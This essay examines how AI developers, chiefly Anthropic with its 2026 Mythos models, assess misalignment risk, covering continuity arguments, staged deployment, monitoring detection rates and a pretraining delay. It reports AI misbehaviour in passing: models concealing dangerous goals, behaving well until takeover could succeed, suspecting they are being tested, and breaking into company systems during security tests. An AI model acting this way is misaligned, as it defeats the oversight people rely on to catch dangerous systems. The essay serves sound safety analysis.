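Suppose better training halves the chance that a model attempts something harmful in a year, from 1% to 0.5%, while greater skill and independence raise the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 4%. The risk then doubles, from 0.01% to 0.02%. These numbers are invented, because Anthropic gave none. It judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

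Without numbers, two readers can agree that a risk is "very low" while their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. The harm is also indirect, because Anthropic was most concerned about actions that would greatly raise the chance of a later catastrophe, for example by half, which would turn a 2% chance into 3%. To compare a "very low" rating with a limit on the chance of catastrophe, an outsider would need to know both the starting chance and how likely such an action is to be attempted and succeed.

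Anthropic lists 21 reasons to expect that the six routes won't lead to major harm, and rates 11 as moderate and 10 as weak. Many modest reasons can together make a strong case if they are independent. But one reason appears under all six routes, that the model probably isn't inclined to take them, and the evidence for it comes largely from the same alignment tests. If those tests are misleading, the case weakens for all six routes.

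The company also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors made Mythos Preview dangerous, but said the same standard of work wouldn't be good enough for more capable models. It concluded that safeguards have to improve faster as capability grows. If each new model is four times as likely as the last to succeed when it attempts something harmful, such attempts must become a quarter as frequent just to keep the risk the same.

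### The continuity argument

Part of the case for Mythos Preview was a continuity argument, the inference that a new AI model is probably safe because similar earlier models proved safe. Anthropic reasoned that its earlier models were too poor at deception to hide a dangerous goal reliably through heavy use, so if one had pursued such a goal, somebody would have seen signs of it. Nobody did, so Anthropic concluded that its process tends to produce models without dangerous goals, and that a new model from much the same process probably lacks them too.

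The jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases, so Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before. Anthropic still gave it some weight because Anthropic thought the argument held for the parts of development that matter most to alignment.

A large jump in capability weakens in two ways the evidence that a model is safe. The new model can do things no earlier model could, so earlier records don't cover them. It may also be better at hiding a dangerous goal. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance of such a goal at 5%. If a model with that goal would reveal it nine times in ten, a clean record lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If a more capable model would reveal it only two times in ten, the same record lowers the chance only to about 4%.

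Anthropic acknowledges other gaps. Somebody could corrupt one model's training data and make that model unlike its predecessors. A model might also be so wary of getting caught that it did nothing suspicious for months, although Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model could do this without slipping up earlier. When Anthropic's researchers tried to create misaligned models on purpose, small changes to normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, but they used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were far less capable.

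The same document warns that alignment is very sensitive to the details of a model's final training, so its findings might not apply even to a similar successor. If small changes in training can matter that much, the continuity argument is weaker than it seems, because a series of good models is weaker evidence that the next one will be good.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still used experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that its models were unlikely to have severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment. It listed the possibility of sudden changes with scale as one limit of its analysis.

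In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic was right to revise the rating, but nobody outside the company can tell whether its estimate of the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

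*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the November system card for Mythos 5.2 presented its alignment risk update as a change from earlier assessments. This saves effort, but small changes accumulate. If each version carries 20% more risk than the last, an increase that might look tolerable every time, the tenth successor carries about six times the original risk. The space shuttle's managers made a similar mistake before the *Challenger* disaster. An assessor should compare every version with both its predecessor and the limit set at the start.

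### Whether safety measures can make things worse

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use a gloomier climbing analogy than Anthropic's mountain guide. A rock climber who is certain to fall asks, four feet up, for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her get higher first, so giving it to her would be irresponsible. They argue that AI safety measures may work the same way, by postponing the first serious failure until AI is more powerful and the failure does more harm.

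The argument has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen. (They suggest counting events that directly kill at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome.
3. Safety measures mean that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues call this highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

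A numerical example shows how the argument works and where it is vulnerable. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of a serious failure every year, and the harm from a failure starts at one unit and grows by 5% a year. The first failure does 1.25 units of harm on average. If safety measures cut the yearly chance to 5%, the first failure usually comes later and does 20 units of harm on average. The argument is right about the first failure. But if people survive each failure and carry on, the safety measures reduce the expected harm over the first ten years from 2.5 units to 0.6, because there are a quarter as many failures.

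The conclusion therefore depends on treating the first failure as special. It would be special if a small early disaster frightened people into stopping, just as a short fall might send the climber home with a broken ankle. The argument can't establish whether an AI disaster would have that effect, because that depends on politics.

Of the three replies that Cappelen and colleagues consider, the optimistic one denies that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. A falling failure rate is not enough for this. If the rate halves every five years while the harm from a failure doubles, the expected harm per year stays the same. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can stay ahead, because fallible people have to write the rules and the code. They also argue that safety takes increasing precision, while great power can cause harm even when used at random. And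 if AI helps to keep safety level with danger, a chance fluctuation will sooner or later put danger ahead.

These are good reasons to demand evidence from optimists, but they don't make failure certain. A fluctuation causes a disaster only if it exceeds the safety margin, and a small controller that blocks large payments needn't become more precise as the AI it controls becomes more capable. The harm may also have an upper limit. Once a failure could kill everyone, more power can hardly make it worse, and delaying that failure is a gain. Cappelen and colleagues accept that such a limit would restrict their argument, but point out that some fates might be worse than extinction.

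Mitigation means accepting that an AI system will fail and limiting the harm when it does. Critics object that the same fallible people have to build the safeguards, that some harm can't be undone, and that the safeguards may also only delay a catastrophe. They concede, however, that safeguards that make failure both less likely and less harmful could be a great idea. Limits on what an AI system can reach are an example, since they make a break-in less likely and contain the damage if one happens.

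The third strategy, holism, is to consider more than the first failure. Some holists expect people to learn from that failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the reasoning about one climb applies to every later climb, but the ten-year calculation shows that this reply is weak, because each failure can be worse than it would have been while the total harm falls. Other holists think AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues find those benefits too speculative to rely on. A third group says that if catastrophe is coming anyway, people may as well prevent the smaller disasters on the way. Cappelen and colleagues admit that this case is complicated, but add that AI that seems safe attracts money and could bring the catastrophe forward.

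The most useful part of the argument for judging a real system is that some safety measures become a reason to give the system more power. Anthropic's most careful model, for example, was also the one its staff let work most independently. If a developer keeps an agent's payment limit at $100, better training makes the agent safer, but if the developer raises the limit to $10,000 after a good year, the assessor has to judge the training and the new limit together.

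### Getting it right at the first attempt

Cappelen and colleagues picture danger rising gradually. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe something closer to a threshold, which separates AI systems that couldn't overpower humanity if they tried from systems that could. People survive the failures of systems below the threshold. Developers can test their methods only on those systems, but the methods have to work the first time they are used on a system above it.

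Evidence from earlier systems may not apply to the first one that could rebel successfully, because that system is more capable than anything people have tested and is also in a new situation. A system that wanted power might behave well while rebellion would fail, and stop once rebellion could succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task of making AI safe to launching a space probe, which engineers can work on for years but can't reach for repairs after launch.

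Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had already accepted only part of this argument in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but he thought they could learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can study deception in models too weak to benefit from it, and if a behavior appears in ten successive models, they are unlikely to be surprised by it in the eleventh.

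The security incidents of 2026 offer evidence for both sides. They revealed dangerous recklessness while models could still do only limited harm, which is the kind of warning Christiano would expect. But the warning came by accident, after the planned checks had missed the problem. It also did not ensure a fix, since newer Claude models still behaved dangerously in simulations.

Developers could use forecasts to test how well the behavior of weaker models predicts that of stronger ones. Before testing a new model, they would write down how often they expect it to deceive people or exceed its permissions, judging only from earlier models. If they forecast 2% and find about 2%, and their forecasts stay this accurate across several large jumps in capability, they have some reason for confidence about the next jump. If they forecast 2% and find 30%, their forecasts are too unreliable to justify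 a step they can't reverse. Even perfect forecasts wouldn't fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because tests of systems too weak to overpower humanity can't show what a system would do once it was strong enough.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that there is such a line. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system's power is different from its capability and depends on what people connect it to and let it decide. Organisations usually want to see reliable work on minor matters before they hand over important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to find faults. They recommend making society better at limiting damage and recovering from it.

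Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview is a small test of this view. Staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review and six weeks before the public heard about the model's risks. By April, rather than decades later, it was working on research, training and security, and had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic considered. But the company gave it no authority over access permissions, and required human review when it worked on critical parts of research.

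Anthropic expects to rely less on such review as models improve. So Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about hospitals and courts, but the danger that worries Yudkowsky and Soares would probably appear first inside an AI company, because AI companies are the first to give new models important work.

### Releasing a system in stages

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on what builders and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice." One of those choices is how quickly to expand a system's use.

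Aircraft makers put a new model into service gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand. A thousand flights can't support confidence in 62 million, but regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass safely, the longer record supports confidence in another six months with a larger fleet.

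In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how large each stage can be. They used conservative Bayesian inference, starting from the assessor's belief that the system has no fault that could cause the accident in question. The result, which they call the confidence horizon, is the amount of further use for which the chance of an accident stays acceptable even in the worst case.

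Suppose an assessor is 92% sure that an AI system has no such fault, and will accept a 5% chance of an accident in the next stage. A company runs 100 copies for two months, or 200 copy-months, without an accident. If there is a fault after all, the most troublesome kind would cause accidents rarely enough to have caused none in the trial but often enough to cause one soon afterwards, which in this case means about once in 540 copy-months.

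A system with that fault had a 69% chance of getting through the trial, so the clean result lowers the chance that the fault exists from 8% to 5.7%. Over another 1,000 copy-months, a faulty system would have an 84% chance of an accident. The overall chance of an accident is therefore 5.7% × 84%, or about 4.8%.

The trial justifies about five times as much further use. The company could run its 100 copies for ten more months or run 1,000 copies for one month. If it runs 1,000 copies and nothing goes wrong, it will have 1,200 trouble-free copy-months and can plan for another 6,000.

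The result depends heavily on the starting belief. These are figures from Bishop and colleagues for 95% confidence that the next stage will pass without an accident:

| Initial belief that there is no fault | Further use, as a multiple of past use | Further time if the fleet grows steadily, as a multiple of time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.095 |
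| 7% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

After a safe year with a fleet of constant size, an assessor who starts at 50% can approve only about ten more weeks. A growing fleet reaches the same total use sooner. If a company adds copies at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the present total takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long. That leaves 1.45 years after the first year, compared with five for a fleet of constant size.

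### What staging assumes

Bishop and colleagues think an assessor might reasonably start with high confidence in a simple safety device on a vehicle that works in a mine. They don't expect such confidence for a car that can drive on any road, and it is even harder to justify for a large language model. The assessor can instead start from a belief that the failure rate is below some small limit, but then the method can never predict a rate below that limit. With a limit of one in 1,000, even a billion trips without a failure wouldn't improve the estimate.

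Starting beliefs can also be badly wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite as examples the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear power station, both of which went into operation after thorough and costly safety assessments.

The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes in a way that makes accidents more likely, and that past tasks are a fair sample of future ones. For example, a record of safe driving in summer is little evidence of safety on ice. A single accident destroys the confidence built up by the method. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, since a system that should have one serious accident in 100 million kilometres shouldn't have one in the first 100,000.

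Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that count driving from before a software change as evidence if there is reason to believe the change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of a driverless vehicle in a new setting. After 200 clean scenarios there, worst-case confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to 89.9%, where it levels off because more old evidence can't remove the doubt about whether that evidence still applies.

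A more basic limit is that staging doesn't by itself prevent an accident. In the example of the 100 copies, the system had an 8% chance of being faulty at the outset. If it is faulty and the company keeps expanding after every stage that passes without trouble, an accident will eventually happen. Staging helps when an accident in a small fleet does less harm than one in a large fleet, or when smaller problems reveal the fault first. If a single copy could do irreparable damage, starting with 100 copies instead of a million probably only delays the disaster.

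### How Anthropic releases models now

Anthropic divided its 2026 releases mainly to defend against misuse, although they look like stages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model in two forms in June. Fable 5 was available to everyone and passes requests on some dangerous topics to an older model, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept the division in November and invited organisations in security and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2.

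The arrangement keeps dangerous capabilities away from most people, but it gives less protection against a flaw in the model's own behavior, because the general public is exposed to that flaw on the first day.

The records are also short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the first three each had only nine to twelve weeks before the next announcement. Under Bishop and colleagues' assumptions, the count of clean use restarts with each version unless the developer can show that the change did not make the model less safe.

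Verma and Tkeshelashvili want staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation to matter more than tests before release. They note that the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did not reveal the model's most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in later internal use. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural checks, the model had also privately considered that it might be in a test.

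### The delay of November 2026

Developers can also wait before building the next model. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei announced a delay on 30 November. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

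StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces a passage saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the pause. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

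Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Much of the progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research does not stop. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

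Waiting periods might gain more time. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If the rule lasted, Lifland expected it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes as law, Lifland expected delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they could share the same mistakes.

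All these figures measure time, which helps only if people use it. Anthropic's staff have at least six more weeks to improve security and alignment before training starts on the company's next model, but the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities in general by only a few days. It is therefore a better reason to trust the next Claude model than to feel safer about AI as a whole. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, whereas Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

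### When to widen, hold or withdraw trust

An assessor should write down the conditions for the next release before the new version exists, because a weak case starts to look adequate once a product is finished and customers are waiting. The conditions should begin with the acceptable chance of catastrophe over all use. A developer who wants ten times as much use then needs evidence that the rate of catastrophic failure has fallen tenfold, or a restriction that makes such a failure less likely by the same factor.

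A developer can reasonably trust a system with more when the same version has a clean record on similar work, and that record is long enough for the size of the next stage. The assessor also needs to know that problems would have been visible. To check this, testers can stage 100 harmless imitations of the feared behaviour and count how many the staff or monitors notice. A year without detected problems is informative if they notice 95 of the imitations, but not if they notice 20. The developer should also be able to return to the previous version quickly and have practised doing so.

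When evidence is missing, the assessor should hold trust at its current level, keeping the number of copies and their permissions fixed while the system builds a track record. A new version has little track record, and neither does an old version given a new kind of job. The assessor should also hold trust when capability jumps by more than it ever has in the developer's history, or when a forecast of the model's behaviour turns out badly wrong. The developer can still use a new model for jobs whose failures people can repair.

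Trust should fall faster than it rises. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system is safe, then sees a near miss of a kind that occurs in 1% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. Confidence should drop to 31%, even though nobody was harmed. Discovering a false assumption should have a similar effect. If a supposedly isolated test had internet access, or two supposedly independent safeguards share a login system, the assessor should go back to the last stage that was justified without that assumption.

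The developer should also say in advance what a worse rating will change. Anthropic gave its worse rating in the same document that introduced a more capable model, and it released that model for general use. When a rating gets worse, an assessor should ask which permissions or uses the developer will remove. If there are none, the assessor should leave the rating out of the case for release.
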